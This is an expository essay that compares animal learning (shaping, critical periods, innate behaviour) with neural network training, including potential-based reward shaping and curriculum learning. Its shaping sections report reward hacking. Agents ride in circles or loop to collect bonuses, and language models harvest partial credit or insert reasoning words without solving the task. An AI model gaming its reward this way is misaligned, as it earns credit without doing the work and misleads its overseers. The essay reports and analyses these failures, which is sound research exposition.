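# Biological analogies for neural network training: shaping, critical periods and innate priors

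## Animal learning and network training in outline

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure starts these numbers at random and then changes them a little at a time, in response to examples, until the program can name the object in a photograph or continue a sentence acceptably well. Researchers who want to explain what a network learns in training, and how well it generalises (copes with cases it never met in training), often borrow from psychologists and biologists, who have studied animal learning for over a century. Much of what they borrow concerns three ideas: shaping, in which a trainer teaches a behaviour by rewarding steps towards it; critical periods and imprinting, in which early experience has effects that later experience does not undo; and innate behaviour, which an animal shows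 without learning it.

### Learning and instinct in animals

An animal tends to perform an action more often in similar situations if the action brings food, and less often if it brings nothing. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021) write in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice* that it plays a large part in harmful habits, such as gambling and overeating, as well as in useful ones.

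When the reward stops, the behaviour fades, which psychologists call extinction, but the animal has not necessarily forgotten what it learned. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes a typical experiment in which the experimenter rewards an action, withdraws the reward, then restores it. The behaviour usually comes back much faster than the animal first learned it. An animal that learns an action in one place and undergoes extinction in another will also often resume the action when it returns to the first. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* takes this as a sign that extinction is at least partly new learning, in which the animal learns to withhold the action in a particular context while the old association survives.

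In operant conditioning, a trainer can only reward an action the animal performs. Shaping, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner named, gets around this limit. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* repeats the standard definition, "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations". The trainer rewards a rough version of the target behaviour, then withholds the reward until the animal does something closer. In a recent example, the experimenters in *No Sex‐Differences in Learning Trap‐Gap Problems in Zebra Finches* wanted the small songbirds to pull strings to reach millet seed. They let the birds get used to the feeding boards, then took them through seven steps. In the first four, a bird passed a three-minute trial by eating all the seed from three of four baited wells, and it moved to the next step after three passes in a row.

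The zebra finch also supplies a standard example of a critical period, a window in which an experience, or its absence, has an effect that later experience does not undo. Only the males sing, and a young male bases his song on that of an adult tutor. Gogola, Gores and London (2019), in *Inhibitory cell populations depend on age, sex, and prior experience*, put the window at roughly 30 to 65 days after hatching. Adult males sing all day, every day, so the young bird always has songs to copy. Kunzelman, Batistuzzo and London (2025), in *Chromatin Profiling Reveals Distinct Male and Female Trajectories for Developmental Learning Potential*, point out that it is his ability to learn from them that changes. A male that hears no song during those weeks can still copy one later, but a male that has already learned a song cannot replace it. Experience, as well as age, therefore helps to close the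 window.

Researchers use the terms "critical period" and "sensitive period" inconsistently. Kunzelman and colleagues treat them as synonyms, while Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, distinguish them by permanence. By their definition, changes made in a critical period are fixed, while those made in a sensitive period are large but can still be revised. This second usage is more helpful because experimenters can test whether a period is critical by trying to reverse its effects.

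Imprinting is the rapid learning by which a young animal comes to know whom or what to follow. The most famous example is Konrad Lorenz's goslings, which followed him. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which laboratory chicks spent 15 minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder and then preferred that object for at least two days. McCabe describes the window for imprinting, a few days after hatching, as a sensitive period.

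Some behaviour needs no such lesson. The oldfield mouse of North America digs a burrow with a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just short of the surface. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, report that laboratory-born mice that have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig produce the same design. They do so even when raised by deer mice, a related species that digs short burrows with no escape tunnel. Not all behavioural differences between wild populations are innate. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but Hoekstra and Robinson note that the difference vanished in offspring raised in the same laboratory.

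### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to AI models for scientists who do not program, explains that engineers usually fix the number of layers and units at the outset. Training then alters only the weights and a few similar numbers called biases. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and training adjusts the weights to make it small.

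The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The procedure moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A toy network with one weight $w$ predicts $w$ times its input. For an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, with $(2w-6)^2$ as the loss, the best weight is 3. If training starts at $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.05, the first step takes the weight to 1.8, the second to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight alternates between 1 and 5 indefinitely, and with any larger rate it moves farther from 3 at each step. Real networks have similar problems.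 *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of tiny steps when the rate is too small and of wild bouncing or divergence when it is too large. Engineers often lower the rate as training goes on, so late examples may move the weights less than early ones simply because of the schedule the engineers chose.

The starting values of a network's weights, called the initialisation, are normally random. Training then updates the weights once per batch of data. Each update is a step, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. Experimenters often measure a network's "age" in epochs, but the unit means little without the size of the dataset. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a network with 20 hidden units that takes one step per epoch, on all its data at once, for 100,000 epochs. The language model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) also took 100,000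 steps in its main training run, with about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. That run covered about 9% of the available text without repeating any, which is less than a tenth of one epoch.

### The stages of a language model

Language models go through several stages of training. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model reads text and learns to predict each token from those before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximizing $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual next token $x_t$. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions.

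Midtraining ends this stage with a selected mixture of data, often richer in mathematics, code and worked answers. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists two other changes that commonly come with it, a new learning-rate schedule and longer input texts. Fine-tuning then continues training on narrower data, typically instructions paired with good responses. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the coding model's developers preferred RLVR because all their tasks allowed such a check and a learned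 judge would have added noise.

The stages differ enormously in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of a model family's training, which included up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts everything after that at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure. The stages differ less in time, partly because Ettinger and colleagues ran each of the later ones several times with different settings. For the larger model, they count about 47 days up to the end of the long-document stage and about 9 days for the rest.

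Newer and larger models are trained in the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in the company's published constitution. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage covering mathematics, software engineering, office work, web search and safety, in which the model attempts each task 16 times.

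The boundaries between training stages are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition. The midtraining in *Closing the Loop* used instructions paired with responses and scored the model only on the responses, which another team might well call fine-tuning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) has no separate procedures for the stages.

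Reinforcement learning works much like operant conditioning, in that the model acts and the consequence makes the act more or less likely. But animal training has almost no equivalent of pretraining or fine-tuning on written responses, where the model receives the right continuation whatever it would have produced itself.

### Three processes in the animal

Three processes shape an adult animal's behaviour. Evolution selects among genomes over many generations, development builds a body and a brain from one genome, and learning changes that brain in response to the individual's experience. Outsiders tend to forget development, which does not reduce to either of the others. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe how gradients of signalling molecules lay out the main axes of the mammalian cortex in the womb, and how spontaneous waves of activity in the retina help to wire the visual areas before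 the eyes open.

Researchers disagree on how to match engineers' design choices and gradient descent to the three biological processes. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training from random weights may resemble evolution more than it resembles an adult learning a new concept. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares the model's written specification to the genome and counts everything that follows from it, including training, as development. *Impacts of Darwinian Evolution on Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats the pretrained network as the first ancestor, with evolution beginning afterwards in a population of altered copies. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) describes evolution as a second optimisation process, separate from training, in which genes are the adjustable parameters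 and fitness is the objective. It notes that in machine learning people have traditionally done the work of this second process by hand.

Whether pretraining is compared to development or to evolution affects what a researcher should expect to find. If it is like development, it is a natural place to look for critical periods. If it is like evolution, the animal's infancy has to correspond to something after pretraining, and a lasting effect of early pretraining data would need a biological parallel other than a critical period.

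### Three claims an analogy can make

A statement such as "networks have critical periods" can mean that networks and animals respond similarly to similar treatment, or that they do so for the same reason. It can also imply that a method that works on one will work on the other. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The claim about behaviour is the easiest to check. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently alters its visual cortex. To test for a similar effect in a network, an experimenter can blur the images early in training, then switch to sharp ones and see whether the network's accuracy recovers.

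Similar behaviour does not establish a shared cause, even within one species. In an experiment that McCabe describes, chicks that had spent 15 minutes or an hour with an object showed about the same preference for it the next day. The groups were still in different states, since the longer training made the preference more resistant to later exposure to a new object. Initial performance can also fail to reveal differences between networks. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) simulated evolution and individual learning as separate steps. Evolution left the networks with biases that did not affect their initial performance but made them learn about ten times faster.

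To support a claim about cause, a researcher has to alter the suspected cause and see whether the effect changes. Whether the brain and a network share a cause also depends on how abstractly the researcher states it. Gorzek and Trachtenberg attribute the closing of the visual critical period to maturing inhibition and to a loss of plasticity (the capacity to change with experience) at the connections that bring signals into the cortex. An ordinary image-recognition network has no inhibitory cells that mature, so at that level the causes cannot be the same. They might still match at a more general level, for instance if early learning in both systems uses up something that later learning needs, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

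The claim about method depends less on the other two than it seems to. Shaping could help both a finch and a language model, however different their internal mechanisms, simply because neither can earn a reward for something it never does. Even when the cause is shared, the same remedy may not make sense, because engineers can save a copy of a network and go back to it, which trainers cannot do with an animal. The Mellum2 developers did this when they trained two versions of their model in separate runs from saved copies. If an early experience would affect an animal for life, a developer may be able to undo its effect on a network by retraining from an earlier copy. Finding out whether a borrowed method is worth using therefore requires a trial on networks that compares it with the same amount of training without it.

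## Rewarding steps towards a goal

Suppose a trainer wants a hungry pigeon to peck a disc on the wall, something it has never done. She starts with the closest thing it already does, which is to turn towards the wall now and then, and gives it grain each time. The bird turns more often, and some of the turns end in a step towards the wall, so she begins to reward only those. After that, the bird must come right up to the disc to earn grain, then move its head towards it, then touch it, and finally peck it.

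In each round of Skinner's procedure, reward makes the current approximation frequent. Because no animal repeats an action exactly, a few of the many repetitions come closer to the target, and the trainer selects those by raising the requirement. Her main difficulty is timing. If she raises the requirement too soon, the bird rarely earns a reward, and what it has learned fades through extinction. If she waits too long, she strengthens an intermediate habit that may be hard to change. The zebra finch experimenters dealt with this by fixing the pass mark in advance.

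### When success never comes by chance

Engineers call the learner in reinforcement learning an agent, its current situation a state and its rule for choosing actions a policy. The reward is a number, and it is called sparse if it is zero except on success. Although sparse rewards are easy to specify, they are hard to learn from, because an agent that has never succeeded has received the same reward for everything it has tried. The difficulty is much greater in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.7 completes a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, and one with probability 0.5 completes it about once in a million.

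In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms to press buttons, open windows and operate kitchen appliances. The arm received a reward of 0 at each time step until the object reached its goal position, and 1 at each time step after that. In runs where the arm happened to reach the goal, it soon learned the best policy. In many other runs it never reached the goal, and the score stayed at zero. The same thing can happen to a language model. A common training method samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if every response scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from.

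*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the computational use of shaping from Skinner through Dorigo and Colombetti, who trained physical robots in the 1990s. The term also acquired a narrower meaning, reward shaping, in which the designer adds an extra reward $F$ to the task's own reward $R$. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it on $R$ alone.

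The best-known problem with this approach is that an agent can keep earning rewards for progress without reaching the goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

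### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. They give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The theorem holds that, whatever potentials the designer picks, a policy is best with the bonus exactly when it is best without it.

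The proof takes a few lines. Consider any path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses along it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the path never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the path ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which also removes the term. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount and cannot alter their ranking. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that a near-optimal policy also remains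 near-optimal.

A corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, shows the difference that the form of the bonus makes. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell forward or back at each step. It receives a reward of 1 on entering cell 5, which ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight to the end is worth $0.99^4$, or about 0.96. Now suppose the designer naively adds 0.1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. The straight walk is then worth about 1.45, while an agent that goes back and forth between cells 0 and 1 for ever collects the bonus on every second step:

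$$0.1\,(1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 5.03$$

Even in cell 4, one step from the end, the agent does better to turn round, because finishing from there is worth 1.1 and going back and forth is worth 4.97. This back-and-forth path is the one-dimensional equivalent of the bicycle's circle.

Suppose instead that the designer makes the potential 0.1 times the cell number, with zero for cell 5. A step from cell 0 to cell 1 now earns $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0 = 0.099$. The step back earns $-0.1$, which is discounted to $-0.099$ because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds up to zero. On the straight walk, the first four steps earn a little under 0.1 each and the last earns $-0.4$. After discounting, these bonuses also add up to zero. Finishing is still worth 0.96, as it was before any shaping, and pacing is worth 0. But the agent now receives a reward for its first step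 forward, long before it has seen the end of the corridor.

The potential must be zero when the episode ends. If a trapdoor beside the start ended the episode with no task reward but had a potential of 2, falling through it would earn a bonus of 1.98, about twice what the end of the corridor is worth. According to Bahrpeyma, a 2017 paper by Grześ showed that a learner can settle on a different solution when designers break this rule.

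Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states or what the task rewards, only potential-based bonuses are certain to be safe. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task, and Bahrpeyma reviews several recent methods that rely on extra assumptions or corrections. One, from 2025, uses the agent's estimates of the task's value to adjust any bonus that would make a worse action look better. On the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, this method kept the benefit of a bonus for exploring. Earlier corrections modeled on the theorem had lost that benefit.

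### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that the bonus will not harm the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the potentials. The ideal potential of a state would be the total reward that the best policy can collect from there, because the agent would then have to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those totals would have little need to train an agent, so in practice designers estimate them. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which a move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they made the potential rise with each flag.

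Results on larger problems are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares ordinary and potential-based bonuses for a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses made learning only marginally faster, but the designer could choose their size with much less care. Bahrpeyma also cites an experiment in which adding a constant to every potential made a neural network learn better, although in the idealised theory such a shift makes no important difference.

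The theorem also describes a different method from Skinner's. Once the pigeon walks up to the disc, the trainer stops rewarding it for turning its head. In the theorem's basic form the potentials are fixed, so the bonus for a given step stays the same throughout training. Both methods prevent the agent from accumulating reward by repeating the early steps, but the trainer does this by withdrawing the reward, while the potential-based method gives a negative bonus for moving back. Skinner's trainer also intends turning the head to be the pigeon's best option for a while, whereas a potential-based bonus never makes an intermediate step the best policy unless it already was.

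Some simple learners keep a table of how good each action is in each state. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that giving such a learner the bonus has the same effect as starting its table at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero, as long as it chooses by comparing the actions available in the same state. Bahrpeyma also explains this result. In this simple case, reward shaping amounts to an initial hint about which states are promising, so it has more in common with an innate prior than with a trainer who changes her demands.

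Designers can let the potentials change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the bonuses still cancel if each one uses the potentials in force when the agent leaves one state and arrives at the next:

$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

The total is now $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, where $\Phi_0$ is the first set of potentials. The designer can therefore revise her estimates as the agent improves, which brings the method a little closer to a trainer's. Bahrpeyma warns that software can easily break the pairing. Many agents store experience and learn from it again later. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored step but not that of the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. A subtler difficulty arises when the potentials depend on the agent's own changing estimates. The guarantee then covers a larger system that includes the agent's internal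 state, and it may not carry over to the original task.

### Learning the potentials automatically

Choosing potentials by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so researchers have long tried to automate it. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had an agent practise on a series of easy tasks and learn to predict intermediate rewards, which it then used on harder ones. Müller and Kudenko get the potentials from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They show it two pictures of a robot's surroundings with a short description of the goal and ask which picture is closer to success. They train a second network on these answers to score each picture, and the score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. They keep it below 1 so that reaching the goal, which earns 1, still yields a positive reward after the bonus is added.

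The vision-language models were small and not very good at comparing pictures. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever the pictures showed. In the button-pressing task, the model was right in only 59% of comparisons, yet the arm learned the task faster than with a hand-designed dense reward. On two other tasks, the model did no better than chance, and the arm learned only slightly faster than with the sparse reward alone.

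Müller and Kudenko also ran an older method that adds the learned score to the reward directly, without taking differences. The older method matched their own on two tasks and interfered with learning on three others, where errors in the labels could lead the arm to settle on a worse policy. This is good evidence that the theorem matters in practice. They also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Gains over the sparse reward became clear once 60% of the answers were right. The arm started slowly but still learned to open the door even when every answer was wrong.

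### Sparse and dense rewards for language models

A dense reward gives partial credit, while a sparse reward gives credit only for success. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using tasks small enough to measure how often each model succeeded before training. In one task, the model had to produce a film quotation word for word. The sparse reward required the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was $1 - D/n$, where $D$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the response into the quotation and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two.

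The other task was a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The models had to find the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each response for five milestones towards the solution and gave credit for each one reached. The table shows how often the models succeeded before and after training.

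| Model and task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model, first trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

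Dense reward helped most with models that already succeeded on rare occasions. Clay and colleagues conclude that it can teach a model behaviour to which the model originally gave almost no probability, contrary to the common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already find with enough tries. Their results support a weaker claim, because at 3.9% per try the original model would almost certainly have solved the AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training, and the dense reward did not help it at all. Perhaps its responses were all about equally far from the quotation, so training had no better variant to reinforce. An animal trainer has the same problem if nothing the animal does resembles the first step.

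The experiment is also a favourable case for shaping, because the experimenters knew the answer and could base the milestones on it. Few people training a model on new problems can do that.

Partial credit also had drawbacks. After Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B until it produced the quotation 14% of the time, the sparse reward worked better than the dense one. The quotation is 68 characters long, so a response with one wrong letter still earned more than 98% of the full dense reward, and correcting that letter added little.

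Under the dense reward, the model that had learned to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem raised its average score to about 0.6 but never gave the correct answer. Clay and colleagues read this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the highest score a response could get without the right answer, either by passing all five milestones or by answering 118, the result of counting the pair (0, 0) twice. An average near 0.6 suggests that the model had collected almost all the available partial credit and stopped there, much like a pigeon that keeps standing near the disc because its trainer rewarded it for doing so for too long.

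A model's performance can rise after training with a reward even if the reward taught it nothing. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues replaced the reward with a random number and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts. It still improved on mathematics benchmarks. The same treatment lowered OLMo 3's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that random rewards most often go to whatever a model already does most, so training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens existing habits, good or bad.

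### Exploiting partial credit

The problem with the bicycle has recurred in many later systems. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* played a boat-racing game in which it earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists the extra reward terms that developers now use to train language models, including rewards for suitable length, required format, a certain style and progress at each step. It argues that each added term gives the model something else to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to exploit. For example, a reward for careful reasoning may teach a model to insert the connecting words that careful reasoners use.

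Clay and colleagues had to guard against several such exploits even in their small experiment. A model rewarded for early steps may repeat them, so the researchers deducted 0.3 for going round in circles without reaching the answer. They deducted 0.5 if the response did not end with an answer in the required form. With equal credit for each milestone, a model might get enough reward from three of them and stop, so they gave the later milestones more weight, with values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. This has part of the effect of a trainer gradually raising the requirement for a reward, although the amounts stayed fixed throughout training.

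*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites work that attributes much of this kind of exploitation to adding up the scores for separate steps, which lets a model raise its total by including more steps that score well. Judging a chain of reasoning by its weakest remaining step reduced the problem considerably.

Potential-based bonuses would often have no effect in the usual way of training language models. Nearly all training software sets $\gamma$ to 1. If the potential is zero at the end of a response, the bonuses for that response then add up to minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. A method that compares the total scores of those responses therefore cancels the bonuses out. They can affect training only if they are credited to individual steps or tokens.

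*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewarding individual tokens. A language model first attempts a task with several steps, such as finding its way through a website. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token it wrote, this time with a written description of the relevant skill in its input. Tokens above the average for their step earn a bonus and those below it a penalty. The bonuses and penalties within a step add up to zero, so the attempt's total score stays the same. A separate calculation uses them to set how strongly training reinforces each token.

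High probability may only reflect familiar wording, so the method weakens the bonus when the model's confidence does not correlate with success across a group of attempts. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains on long tasks in three interactive benchmarks. They acknowledge that bonuses that sum to zero within a step do not meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem, which requires a fixed potential for each state. Their method could therefore change which policy is best.

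## Teaching the parts before the whole

A designer can add rewards for progress, or keep the reward the same and change the task so that the learner practises something easier first. Engineers call a deliberate order of tasks or examples a curriculum. Some curricula sort the examples of a single task from easy to hard. Others split the task into component skills, which the learner practises separately before combining them, as a piano student does with the left and right hands.

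*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) describes shaping, a form of curriculum, as a near-universal feature of animal experiments, without which training often fails entirely. But it finds that curricula have had mixed benefits in artificial networks. Much of this difference is due to the kind of curriculum and how often the learner gets any feedback.

### Starting small

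The debate about networks goes back to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), which tested whether a small network could learn grammar from sentences alone. Elman wrote an artificial language in which verbs agreed with their subjects, some verbs needed an object and others could not have one, and relative clauses could sit inside one another, as in "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". The network read one word at a time and predicted the next. It was recurrent, meaning that at each word it also received its own internal state from the previous word, as a kind of memory.

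When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed to master even the training sentences. It sometimes got agreement right across a long relative clause but wrong between two neighbouring words. He then divided the training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences with no relative clauses, the next three raised the share of complex sentences to 25%, 50% and 75%, and the last used only complex ones. After five passes through each set, the network predicted well and handled new sentences.

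Elman pointed out that children hear complex sentences from the beginning, rather than in a graded course like this, while their memory and attention span grow. In a second experiment he therefore used the full language throughout and restricted the network's memory instead. At first he erased its internal state after every third or fourth word. He lengthened the interval between erasures in each phase and stopped erasing in the last. The first phase took 12 passes instead of 5, but the final performance was just as good.

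Elman argued that a short memory hides the long-range connections in a sentence, so the network effectively trains on simple fragments. It first learns which words are nouns, which are plural and which verbs take objects. Gradient descent changes the weights only a little at a time, so later learning has to start from these distinctions, which steers it away from many false solutions.

He also knew of a case where starting small does harm. Suppose a network has to output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the experimenter holds back the example in which both inputs are 1, the other three also fit a simpler rule, "at least one input is 1". The network typically learns this simpler rule and cannot unlearn it when the experimenter adds the missing example. The benefit of an easy start therefore depends on whether the easy examples lead the network towards the right rule.

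Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce Elman's result with a nearly identical grammar and could not. In most versions they also added restrictions on meaning to imitate real language, where the words inside a relative clause usually carry some information about the noun outside it. For example, only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog.

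Rohde and Plaut ran 240 training trials. In half of them, 75% of the sentences were complex throughout, and in the other half the proportion rose to that level in stages. Starting with complex sentences gave better results overall, and the staged approach was not better with any of the six versions of the grammar. The advantage of starting with complex sentences grew as the relative clauses became more informative.

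They then looked for conditions that would favour starting small, and found one that no natural language meets. Every sentence had to be complex, and nothing in a main clause could depend on the clause inside it, not even whether a verb was singular or plural. Under these conditions, the networks trained in stages had an error of 0.064, against 0.105 for the others.

The training settings are a likely reason Elman's network failed on the full language. Rohde and Plaut repeated the comparison with settings similar to his, including a much higher learning rate and starting weights very close to zero. The squared error was 0.088 for networks that started with the complex sentences and 0.107 for those that started small. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error was 0.0042. The settings therefore made about a twentyfold difference, while the order of the sentences made a small difference,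 in the opposite direction from the one Elman found. The success of his staged training remains unexplained, since Rohde and Plaut never reproduced it.

In a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) concluded that limited memory was also unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language grew more like English. Their explanation is that a recurrent network learns short-range patterns first and builds up to longer ones without help. If so, Elman was imposing an order that the network would have followed anyway.

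More recently, Wilcox et al. (2025) organised the BabyLM Challenge to test how much language a network can learn from the amount of text a child might meet. Participants trained language models on at most 100 million words. They report that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a dataset of that size, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a human mind. This weakens the argument that a child's input is too poor to learn from without special help. The results provide little evidence about the effect of input order, because the models differed in many other ways.

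### Sorting examples by difficulty

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition and its current name in machine learning. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of example $z$ in the data that the network must eventually learn from. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, the teacher gives each example a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1 and draws examples from

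$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls and the variety of the examples, measured by their entropy, keeps rising. By the end every weight is 1, so the network is training on the real data. Elman's schedule would not qualify, because it had dropped the simple sentences by the last phase. Pigeon training also differs, because the trainer stops rewarding the early steps.

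Bengio and colleagues compared a curriculum to a continuation method, a technique for finding the lowest point of a very uneven landscape. It first smooths the landscape until only the broad valleys remain, finds the bottom of one, and gradually restores the detail. On this view, training on easy examples first moves the network into a good valley before harder examples add many poor ones.

In their clearest experiment, a network had to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles in small grey images. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 epochs on the easy set. A network trained on both sets together from the start did significantly worse, so the gain did not come simply from seeing more images.

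A second experiment, on text from Wikipedia, showed a much smaller effect. The network had to rank 20,000 words by how well each continued a short passage. Under the curriculum, it first saw only passages made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each further pass through the text added another 5,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 17th to 16th.

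Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, came to the subject from psychology. They start from the fact that people and animals can perform tasks far more complex than they could learn by trial and error, and argue that teaching makes this possible. Bengio and colleagues report that shaping made Krueger and Dayan's recurrent network learn faster, but only if the network gained capacity during training. With fixed capacity, the network did worse with shaping than without it. Bengio and colleagues had seen shaping help at fixed capacity and could not explain the conflict.

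With so many small and contradictory results, the field needed a large comparison. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image-recognition networks. They scored each image by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it. They began training with part of the dataset and added the rest on one of 180 schedules. Some networks received the easy images first, others received the hard ones first, and a control group received images in random order on the same schedules.

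On two standard datasets of small photographs, none of the three orders improved significantly on ordinary training. The random order did as well as the others, so the marginal gains that appeared must have come from the changing size of the dataset.

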